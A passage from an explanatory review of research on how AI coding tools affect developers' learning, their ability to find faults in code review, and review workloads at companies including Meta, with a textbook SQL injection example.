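Nobody seems to have repeated the Trio experiment, but an older study of a different library is consistent with its result. According to InfoQ, researchers at the University of Maribor followed 32 undergraduates through ten weeks of learning React, a JavaScript library for building web pages, in a study published in 2024. Students who relied more on AI to write and debug code tended to get lower final grades, while using it for explanations had no significant link with grades. The direction of cause is unclear, because students who were already struggling may have turned to AI for code more often.

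### Understanding code that an agent wrote

Participants in Shen and Tamkin's study had to write their own questions to a chat assistant. Many developers now use coding agents, which need much less input from a person, and Shen and Tamkin expect these agents to reduce learning further.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that helped with syntax and gave only a few lines of generic code at a time, so they had to write most of the program themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, and no group worked without AI.

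The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about their own code without being able to open it:

| Question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
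| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

On the second question, where guessing would get 50%, many agent users could barely recognise their own program, but a reviewer doesn't need that ability. The last question is closest to review because it asks people to predict what code will do, and the two groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the page behaved without knowing the code behind it.

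The students then had to add features to their programs, this time with only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well, because the students who had used the agent started from better code but understood it less.

How students checked the agent's work was also linked to how much they understood. Six students sometimes sent their next prompt without accepting or rejecting the agent's edits, which were then accepted automatically. They averaged 62% on the questions, while the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%. Those seven had also scored higher on an earlier web programming test, and their average was still below that of the chatbot users. In this experiment, students learned less from reading an agent's changes than from writing the code.

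Students who knew more about web programming built better pages with the chatbot, but nearly all students did well with the agent, so a reader could tell little from a page about the student who submitted it. *ChatGPT* (2026) describes something similar among ten developers who had to change unfamiliar code. All three who had only a medium understanding of the code and no AI failed, while two with the same level of understanding succeeded with AI. These numbers are tiny, but a reviewer who used to assume that whoever submitted a working change must understand it now has less reason to.

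### Finding faults in one's own code and in other people's

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes the experiment closest to code review. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third task. The researchers then planted four faults in each participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, for instance by changing a plus to a minus or reversing a condition. The participants had not known they would have to look for faults.

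| Code | Planted faults found | Time per fault (seconds) | Markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 33 | 2.4% |
| Written with AI | 80% | 42 | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87 | 12.7% |

(The times are estimates that adjust for differences between tasks and participants.)

Participants who worked with AI were worse at finding faults than those who worked without it, but those who had no part in writing the code were worse still. Reviewers normally have no part in writing the code they review, whether a person or a model wrote it. A developer who has worked through a model's code with some care may therefore be better at catching certain faults in it than the colleague who reviews it. This benefit depends on how the developer works. Participants who took more of their program from the model and copied more of the task description into their prompts needed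 longer to find each fault. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially.

Memory explains part of the advantage. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in programs written alone, and for 34% in programs written with AI. Memory helps when someone has altered code that used to be correct, but it wouldn't help with a fault that was there from the start, such as the shop's mistake with the nursery. A careful reader could also find the planted faults from the code and the task description, without knowing how any library behaves. The author's advantage may be much smaller for a broken library contract, because an author who doesn't know the contract could study the code at length and still miss the fault.

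The assistant also cut average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15, while participants later lost only a few seconds per fault. That trade-off may be worthwhile for small programs like these, but Oertel and colleagues did not test whether it is worthwhile in a large system that people maintain for years.

People can often tell when they understand code less well. In Oertel's experiment, 12 of 33 participants said they understood the AI-assisted program less well than their own, 18 rated their understanding of both the same, and three said they understood the AI-assisted program better. Across both kinds of code, people who gave higher ratings found faults faster. Balepur and colleagues also found that people's ratings correlated with their scores. Developers may therefore know when they no longer understand a program, although they often fail to notice that they have misunderstood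 a single library call.

### Whether the effect lasts

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 students three small C programming problems and tested their memory of the work twice. Students with ChatGPT wrote better programs, scoring 89% against 69% for students who had only web search. But they scored 41% against 53% on questions about the work straight afterwards, and the gap was about the same two days later, at 39% against 52%. The students with ChatGPT had also spent about a third less time on the problems, which may account for some of the gap.

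Fan describes a longer study by Barcaui, in which 120 people studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional means. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

An experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, also described by Fan, conflicts with these results. Access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

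*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of pupils and students learning to program, all published by 2025. It found no significant effect on exam results, with an estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations and a range from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. Three of the ten studies let students use AI in the exam, and the results depended significantly on whether they could. An exam taken with AI doesn't show what a student would notice without it, so the combined figure is weak evidence about the knowledge a reviewer brings to a code change.

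These studies test whether people fail to gain a skill. There is little evidence on whether experienced developers lose skills they already have. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) comes closest to observing people over a long period, using the practice records of competitive programmers. Yao could not see who used AI, and inferred it from signs such as more solutions that were right the first time and fewer quick retries. Yao found that programmers with these signs improved less if they seemed to use AI in place of practice, but not if they seemed to use it alongside practice. This finding concerns slower improvement rather than loss of skill, and competitive programming involves short puzzles with few unfamiliar libraries.

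Studies of working developers rarely last long enough to show how their knowledge of a library changes as they use it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) identifies the shortage of long-term studies as the largest gap in the field. So it is unknown whether a developer who learned Trio through an agent would catch up after six months of using it at work, or would still not know what happens when a task fails.

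### Cognitive debt

Some researchers worry more about what a whole team knows than about what each developer knows. Programmers have long used "technical debt" to mean the extra work that hastily shipped code creates later. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), by the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, describes "cognitive debt" as the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its system. Storey points out that no single developer ever understood all of a large system, but enough people understood enough of it to change it safely. A developer may accept working code from a model without building that understanding.

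Other writers use the term "cognitive debt" differently. Some mean reduced brain activity while a person works with AI, and Oertel and colleagues mean that one person understands too little for a particular task. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' discussions, covers both individuals and teams. It defines the debt as the accumulated gap between what people understand and what their current or future work requires them to understand. By that definition, a team takes on debt as soon as it accepts generated code that nobody understands, if it will have to change or repair that code later.

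The team's knowledge matters in review because knowing the library is not always enough. A reviewer who knows Trio would see that one failed request cancels the others, but whether this is a fault depends on what the shop wants. If prices in different currencies must always come from the same moment, the code should discard all three rates, and saving the dollar rate would be the fault. Someone on the team used to know which behavior the shop needed, but if a model wrote the code from a one-line prompt, perhaps nobody ever decided.

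The evidence for cognitive debt in teams comes mainly from practitioners. Oertel and colleagues cite their reports of harder maintenance, fragmented knowledge and lower productivity. These reports are plausible because the experiments show that individuals can produce working code they only partly understand. However, the experiments do not measure how fast a team's understanding declines or how many faults get through review as a result.

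*Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype tool for reducing the debt. A developer builds a guided tour of a system that links users' needs and design decisions to the code and tests, and colleagues can follow it later. AI suggests stops and flags ones that may be out of date, but people choose what to include and write the explanation. Storey deliberately leaves this work to people because developers come to understand a system by working out how to explain it. So far, Storey has demonstrated the tool only on its own code.

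## How well people find faults in code they review

A reviewer can miss a fault even when everything needed to find it is on the screen. To measure how often this happens, researchers plant faults in a code change, ask developers to review it and count how many the developers find. A project's own records can't be used to measure this, because the total number of faults in the code is unknown.

### Familiar and unfamiliar faults

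In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Of the participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about security.

The code used input from outside without checking it. In the version that 80 people received, the input went straight into a command to a database:

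```java
String query =
    "SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'";
```

If someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as the employee ID, the query matches every employee's records. This textbook attack is called SQL injection. The other 66 people received a version that accepted a whole number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. An online shop that accepts an order for minus three books has the same kind of flaw.

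| | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Unchecked number (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found only after a warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Both flaws have the same cause, and reviewers could have spotted either one from the code change alone. People who found the SQL injection mostly said it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. The unchecked number has no familiar pattern, so reviewers had to work out what a negative value would do.

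After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was. The 80 people who had missed it could look again, and 20 of them then found it. One participant said, "at first I was looking mainly for good programming practices". Attention therefore accounts for some of the misses, but the other 60 people did not find the vulnerability even when they knew there was one. Some of them mistook an unrelated bug for it.

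No group reread the code without a warning, so rereading may have produced part of the gain. It probably did little by itself, though, because the researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, which 76 people found on the first reading and nobody found on the second. A general instruction to consider security may help less than this warning did, because it doesn't tell reviewers there is something to find.

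People who routinely thought about vulnerabilities while coding or who often reviewed code were more likely to find the flaw in the first review. Years of professional experience made no significant difference, as in the API blindspot experiments.

### Size, time and memory

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 developers, nearly all professionals, review three changes to a text editor. They asked the reviewers to look only for correctness faults.

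| Change | Lines shown | Faults | Average time (minutes) | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 8 | 59% |
| Large, A | 490 | 9 | 24 | 35% |
| Large, B | 233 | 10 | 27 | 35% |

The faults differed between changes, so the researchers also compared how often reviewers found one kind that appeared in both the small change and change A, a function call with two arguments in the wrong order. In the small change, 76% of reviewers found it. Change A had two such faults, and 36% of reviewers found the first when A was their second review of the session, compared with 40% when A came last. Tiredness was therefore probably not the main cause of the drop from 76%.

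Reviewers spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change, seven on change B and three on change A. People who took longer found more faults, and time was the strongest predictor of success. But more motivated people may both take longer and look harder, so making a hurried reviewer slow down might not help as much. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the large changes overloaded people or just made them put in less effort.

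The researchers tested working memory, the amount of information a person can hold in mind while using it, by having 45 of the participants remember letters while doing sums. Those with higher scores tended to find somewhat more of the faults that require combining several parts of the code. These faults include broken library contracts and the swapped arguments, where the call is in one place and the function's definition in another. Scores had almost no connection with finding other faults.

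The order of files can matter too. Common review tools, including GitHub's, list the files in a change alphabetically. Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022), in *First Come First Served*, examined 219,476 pull requests and found that earlier files received more comments, even after accounting for things like the number of lines added. They then ran an experiment with 106 participants, switching the positions of two files that each contained a planted defect. For one defect, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. If half of reviewers would find such a defect in the first file, about a quarter would find it in the last. Position made no difference for the other defect.

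Baum and colleagues also tested whether grouping related parts of a change together helps reviewers find faults faster. The results favored grouping, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Developers in another experiment did about as well as those in Baum's. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted problems in programs of 75 to 528 lines. Reviewers working without AI found a median of 50% of them, although most of these problems made the code harder to maintain rather than incorrect.

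These rates can't be applied directly to everyday review. The participants did not know the projects, whereas a colleague on the same team usually would. But Braz and Baum excluded people who skipped or rushed the task without writing a comment, so their rates leave out the most careless reviews. All three teams chose code that needs little special knowledge, so the rates are weak evidence of how often reviewers would find faults like those in the blindspot experiments.

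### Where the 400-line limit comes from

Guides to code review often recommend reading no more than about 400 lines at a time. The figure comes from a study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes 2,500 reviews by a team of 50 developers over ten months. SmartBear, which made the review tool, also analysed the data. Reviewers logged far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines, and the article concludes that 200 is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. In promoting its own review guide, SmartBear says defect density is "almost zero after 400".

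The Cisco study could not measure what share of defects reviewers found, because nobody knew how many the code contained. It measured defects found per thousand lines instead, a figure that tends to be high for very small changes whatever the reviewer does. One defect found in a ten-line change counts as 100 per thousand lines, the same rate as 100 defects found in a 1,000-line change.

*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blogger's critical reading of the full account, reports that the defect counts came from a random sample of 300 reviews, 61% of which found no defects. Reviewers also found defects at a fairly steady rate per hour, whatever the size of the change. At 15 defects an hour, someone who stops after one hour would find 75 defects per thousand lines in a 200-line change and 15 in a 1,000-line change. The drop in defects found per line may therefore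 reflect how much time people were willing to spend, rather than a threshold at 400 lines.

Baum's two large changes had 233 and 490 lines, on either side of the supposed 400-line limit, yet reviewers found 35% of the faults in each. Even with only 31 lines to read, reviewers missed four faults in ten. The comparison between the large changes is imperfect because the longer one was mostly moved code and the shorter one had more complicated logic, but it shows that line count alone is a poor guide to difficulty. There is good evidence for keeping changes small and taking time to review them, but little for a threshold of 400 lines.

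### Are AI-written faults harder to see?

People wrote the code in the Braz and Baum experiments. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that a model's code is harder to review. Developers can't get far in changing unfamiliar code themselves without understanding it. Someone reviewing a model's change that has passed its tests doesn't have to understand it, and may approve it in the mistaken belief that they do. As evidence that people often misjudge their own understanding, Spinellis cites research in which they overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices such as can openers.

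This part of the argument also applies to people reviewing a colleague's code, who face no check either. But the colleague probably had to understand the code to write it.

Spinellis also compares how people and models make mistakes. People make them for many reasons, such as a slip, overload or a misapplied rule, and a second person who thinks differently will often notice them. A model generates whatever text is most probable, so its code tends to look correct even when it is wrong. If this makes faults harder to see, reviewers should find a smaller share of models' faults than of people's in comparable changes. Spinellis cites no code review experiment that tests this.

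Comparisons of human-written and AI-generated code give the argument some indirect support. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared almost 800,000 pairs of functions, one written by a person and the other by a model from the same description. The models' functions were about half as long, had about half as many branches and followed more uniform templates. Their typical faults included missing validation, insecure defaults, unused parameters and leftover debugging code. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) studied more than 500,000 samples in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*. They also found that AI-generated code was simpler and more repetitive, but it had more high-risk vulnerabilities.

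If most generated functions follow the same few templates, a faulty one may look much like a sound one. Missing validation is also the kind of flaw that four in five of Braz's reviewers overlooked when it had no familiar pattern. But leftover debugging code should be easy to spot, and short functions with few branches are easier to follow. These studies therefore suggest that plausible-looking code hides some faults more than others.

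The faults that reach the reviewer may also be harder to see because many coding agents have already fixed the ones that made tests fail. The same is true of code written by a person who tests carefully.

### What the label "written by AI" changes

Several experiments kept the code the same but varied what reviewers believed about its author. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt it had supposedly received.

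Participants looked longer at code when it had the label, by up to 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complicated passage. The researchers judged thoroughness by how far the eyes jumped between stopping points, because short jumps suggest closer reading. By this measure the label made no difference, although many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether anyone found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

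A game developer in the study said that strange code probably has a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but is suspect if it came from an AI. This wariness helps with odd-looking code, but it would do little against the plausible-looking faults that worry Spinellis.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments, the one with 385 developers that Rahman and colleagues cite. Participants had to accept or reject a proposed revision, which was either correct or incorrect and was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. The researchers found no statistically supported effect of the label on how often people accepted incorrect revisions or rejected correct ones. They also did not find that the label mattered more when the code was complex. However, people accepted incorrect revisions more often when the surrounding code was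 more complex.

Two smaller experiments did find that people review code differently when it is identified as machine-written. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), 28 participants checked and repaired faulty code that a model had actually written. Those who knew its origin did better. They also used search and navigation tools about 65% more often, though a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in thirteen. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. That experiment predates today's models and used an automated repair tool.

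Reviewers report a much stronger reaction to AI authorship than most of these experiments show. In their survey, Rahman and colleagues also asked how willing people were to accept a revision without further explanation if it had passed its automated checks. For changes meant to tidy code without altering its behavior, 146 respondents were less willing when an AI had written the revision, and 21 were more willing. More experienced reviewers did not differ noticeably from the rest. The questions about human authors always came first, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

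Reviewers are wary of AI-written code and look at it for longer, but the largest experiment found no sign that this improves their decisions. None of these experiments tests whether models' faults are harder to see than people's, because each compared reactions to the same code. A direct test would use real faults made by models and by people, in changes of similar size and difficulty, without telling reviewers who wrote each change.

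### When an AI comments first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Spinellis distinguishes between accepting a wrong suggestion and overlooking a problem because the machine did not point it out. The second is increasingly important in code review because many teams now have an AI system comment on a change before a person reads it.

Tufano and colleagues had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. A third of the reviews started without any comments, and a third started with comments by GPT-4. For the rest, the researchers wrote comments that identified every problem planted in the code and told the developers that an AI had produced them.

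| | No comments supplied | GPT-4's comments | Comments on every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the supplied comments | None | 42% (average) | 100% |
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time (average, minutes) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
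| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

People who started from GPT-4's comments found no more of the planted problems than people who started without them. If the first group had kept all of GPT-4's correct comments and found half of the remaining problems, their reviews would have covered about 71% of the planted problems. This estimate is on the high side, because people and models probably notice many of the same obvious problems. Even so, the reviewers found hardly any planted problems that GPT-4 had missed.

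On average, the reviewers added nearly five issues of their own, but few of these were planted problems. Two outside developers rated the planted problems as more serious than the extra issues GPT-4 raised. GPT-4 missed a serious fault in a number converter, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

Reviewers who had AI comments tended to stay near the lines those comments mentioned. Each commented on about as many lines as a reviewer without them, but different reviewers chose more of the same lines. A second reviewer who sees the same AI comments may therefore add less than one who does not see them.

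The AI comments had no significant effect on reviewers' time or confidence. Even reviewers given a complete list of the planted problems were no faster, perhaps because they had to check each comment against the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which the average time to close a request was longer with automated comments.

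The experiment was too small to show how much GPT-4's comments help or hurt. By a rough calculation from the published figures, they could have done anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a given problem. The comments also came from an older model. Results from the group given complete comments suggest that a better AI reviewer would help people catch more faults, even if they merely followed it, but the risk would then be the faults it still missed.

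It is also unclear how much of this effect is specific to AI, because no group received comments from a human colleague. Any list of comments might draw attention to the lines it mentions. At Cisco, developers had added explanatory notes to about 15% of changes before review, and reviewers found almost no defects in those changes. SmartBear's analysts considered whether the notes had made reviewers less careful, but after reading 300 of these reviews they concluded that the developers had found their own mistakes while writing the notes. The blogger who read the full account thought it more likely that the notes had made reviewers less careful. Notes that a model writes about its own change could have the same effect on reviewers, and no developer would have rechecked the code while writing them.

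*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) quotes a working developer who warned that reviewers may assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". But the developers in that study did not always follow the bot, and they left about 26% of its comments without action.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has finished their own review. They did not test this order, and they acknowledge that it would not save time. Each change would still need a full human review, which is harder to provide when AI is also increasing the number of changes.

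## What happens to human review when AI multiplies the code

Reviewers in an experiment read only a few changes, but at work another change is always waiting, and AI tools make the queue grow faster. Two large studies of working developers found different responses. At one company, people came to review a much smaller share of the changes. Across several hundred others, people kept reviewing but took much longer.

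### One company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized customer-support software company set a target for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests a month within twelve months, with the help of AI. The company does not limit what its developers spend on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

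The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44 pull requests each in April 2026, up from 21 a month in early 2025, and by then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of active developers also grew, so total volume rose by a factor of 3.1. AI doesn't explain all of this increase. The researchers compared developers who had started using AI with colleagues in the same months, and estimated that AI had raised each user's output by a factor of about 1.5.

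The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. He and colleagues count a human review as substantive if it has at least one written comment. The share of pull requests with a substantive review fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

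Percentages hide how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now had about 310:

| Human review received | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

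These numbers are approximate because the published shares are rounded and may not cover the same months as the volume figures. They still show that substantive reviews rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Nearly all the extra pull requests therefore received either a silent approval or no human review, and the number that no second person looked at grew about ninefold.

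Some of the silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but reviewers were approving twice as many changes, and the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61. Reviewers in Baum's study missed many faults even in a 31-line change.

Code written without AI probably lost human review as well. The researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that the AI-authored ones were just as likely as the others to get a human review. Whether a person or an AI wrote the code, a reviewer who knows the Requests library can object to the shop's missing time limit only if the pull request reaches them.

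### Why steady reverts are weak evidence

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it caused trouble, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have become more common if thinner review had let many more faults through. He and colleagues also found that, in the week after merging a change, developers followed AI-authored changes with a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than other changes, and with a new feature 4.8 points more often. This suggests that developers were busier in general, with little sign of extra repair work.

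Both results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, with three times as many pull requests, a steady revert rate still means about three times as many reverts. Developers also can't revert a fault until someone notices it, and nobody will notice the missing time limit until the bank's server stops responding. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

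Substantive review also became slower. Before the volume rose, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a substantive review took more than about 63 hours from the first saved edit to the merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all merged pull requests fell much further because more of them skipped substantive review, so on its own it would have wrongly suggested that the queue had recovered. Late in the study, the company had also begun to let AI review and approve some changes.

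### Hundreds of firms where review slowed down

The economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, of Harvard, studied many more companies in a working paper called *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. Their data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineers' work. They compared firms before and after the adoption of coding agents, using the fact that firms adopted them at different times. A blog post by Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the results of the version dated 14 November 2026, which covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers:

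| Measure | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Tasks completed | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

These firms moved people from writing code to reviewing it, and reviewers commented more on each change. An earlier version, with data up to March 2026, showed the same pattern with mostly smaller effects. In that version, the average time from submission to merge rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

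The day before he read the paper, Woodruff published an essay saying that most teams respond to a large increase in AI code by rubber-stamping it. The paper changed his mind. He now thinks reviewers catch the additional faults and send the code back, which would explain why a third more pull requests did not lead to more bug reports. That is plausible, but bug reports may also not have risen because much of the extra code never reached users, or because some bugs take months to appear.

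The evidence that reviewers read more closely is also weaker than it looks. A change can take longer to approve because the reviewer has a longer queue. Reviewing labour rose by only about 6% per pull request, and not at all per line of code, by a rough calculation from the table. AI tools may also have written some of the extra comments, as they accounted for 23.3% of all review comments by March 2026, according to UA.News. Requests for changes nearly doubled, which is better evidence that reviewers were doing more than approving, though it could also mean that the code they received was worse.

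### Why the two studies differ

The two results are compatible because the code grew much more at the company with the target. Its pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half. At the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, reviewing labour grew slightly faster than the number of pull requests, so people had a chance of keeping up. Each pull request may get as much human review as before when the volume grows by a third and less when it triples, although neither study tested how much growth it takes for review to decline.

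The target may have mattered too, because it counted merged pull requests and so gave developers a reason to get changes approved quickly. He and colleagues regard their estimates of AI's effects as an upper bound because the company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. Jellyfish's customers may also be unusual. Woodruff points out that firms that pay to have their engineering measured are probably more disciplined than most.

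The studies also measured review differently. Chen and Stratton averaged comments over all pull requests, while He's team counted how many pull requests had any human comment. Suppose 40 of 100 pull requests get five comments each, an average of two per pull request. If only 20 of 100 get comments the following year, but those get 14 each, the average rises 40% to 2.8 even though half as many changes have had a substantive review.

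Something similar seems to have happened at the company with the target. The average number of human comments on a developer's pull requests rose after June 2025, even though the share of pull requests with a comment eventually fell by almost half. On average comments and slower review, that company would have looked much like Chen and Stratton's firms. The averages at those firms are therefore consistent with many changes getting little or no human attention.

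Neither study can show whether the software became more dangerous, because neither counted outages. Bug reports include only problems that someone noticed and recorded, and a misaligned button may count as much as a failure that stops every payment for an hour. Serious failures are so rare that they could double without noticeably changing the total. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated changes. That engineer's company now requires a senior colleague to approve any AI-generated code.

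### Why firms can't quickly add reviewers

According to Woodruff, 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data came from people who already knew the code, compared with an expected 17.2% if firms had picked reviewers at random. Since the two figures add up to exactly 100%, the 17.2% may instead be the share of reviews by people who did not know the code. Either way, firms rely mostly on reviewers who know the code.

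This limits how fast review can grow. Suppose the online shop has ten developers, two of whom know the code that fetches exchange rates. If the pull requests for that code triple, those two developers can review three times as many, let most of them wait, or pass some to the other eight. Hiring five more developers doesn't help at first, because they don't know the code or how its libraries fail. They may learn it within a few reviews, as reviewers at Microsoft did, but until then someone who knows the code has to catch what they miss.

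AI may also reduce the supply of future reviewers. Developers who have an agent write code probably learn less about that code, as the Trio experiment suggests for a new library, so an organization can gain code without gaining another person who can review it. He and colleagues cite research by Xu and colleagues on AI-assisted programming, in which the extra maintenance fell on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. Their own study doesn't show whether the company's additional reviewers knew the code they were approving.

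Chen and Stratton also used a model to simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Small changes in the model's assumptions could change these results a lot. But the gap gives managers a strong reason to speed up review, and Woodruff worries that they will do so by approving more changes automatically. Managers could not tell from approval times alone whether this had happened or whether reviewers had become faster because authors sent them smaller, better-tested changes.

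Chen and Stratton also say that the bottleneck could shrink if AI-generated code improves enough to need less manual review. They had not seen that in their data up to March 2026, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). Better models would leave fewer faults for a reviewer to catch, but the reviewer would still need another way to tell which changes contain them.

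### Meta's answer to the backlog

At Meta, code per developer has grown about as fast as total pull requests did at the company with the target. Adams, Banga and colleagues report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) that the average change grew by 105.9% in a year and that developers submitted 51% more changes a month, which together imply about three times as much code per developer. They attribute more than 80% of the rise in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has fallen, and some large groups have had thousands of changes waiting for review. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), a later paper from Meta, says that traditional code review "can no longer keep up".

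Meta responded by ending human review for some changes. Its system, RADAR, first excludes code that needs special care, such as code covered by the US law on company accounts. A model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident in the live service. By default, a change written by a person can skip human review only if its estimated risk is among the lowest 5%. Meta can relax this limit to the lowest 50% for AI-written changes from a set of instructions with a good safety record.

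An AI reviewer then reads the code and sorts its findings into safe categories, such as the removal of unused code, and signs of risk, such as a logic error. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. The reviewer must also rate its confidence at least 8 out of 10. Changes that pass every check can go live without human review.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused incidents one-fiftieth as often as other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often. This is the only one of the three company data sets that includes incidents. However, the comparison can't show that RADAR reviews code as well as people do, because Meta chose these changes for being unlikely to cause trouble.

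An example in the paper shows how much such a choice can matter. If the risk model flags 10% of changes, it might catch 60% of those that later cause an incident. A flagged change would then be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before anyone had reviewed either. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is not a causal estimate. Experts at Meta who examined the incidents apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, but they made that judgment in hindsight.

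The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a duration can't fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that changes reviewed by people took more than three or four times as long to close. The reported 35% fall in the time changes spend waiting for and undergoing review is more believable.

The strategy still makes sense if the risk scores are good, because each routine change that skips the queue leaves people more time to review the others. But a dangerous change can look routine. PayPal's 2012 fix changed two words, and both changes appeared to make the program safer. A system that approves small, defensive edits might well have approved it.

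### How much of the extra code reaches users

Some AI-generated code never goes live. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. After they adopted successive AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, developers saved changes to their code 180% more often, worked on 50% more projects and made 30% more software releases. The study also examined four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total app use did not.

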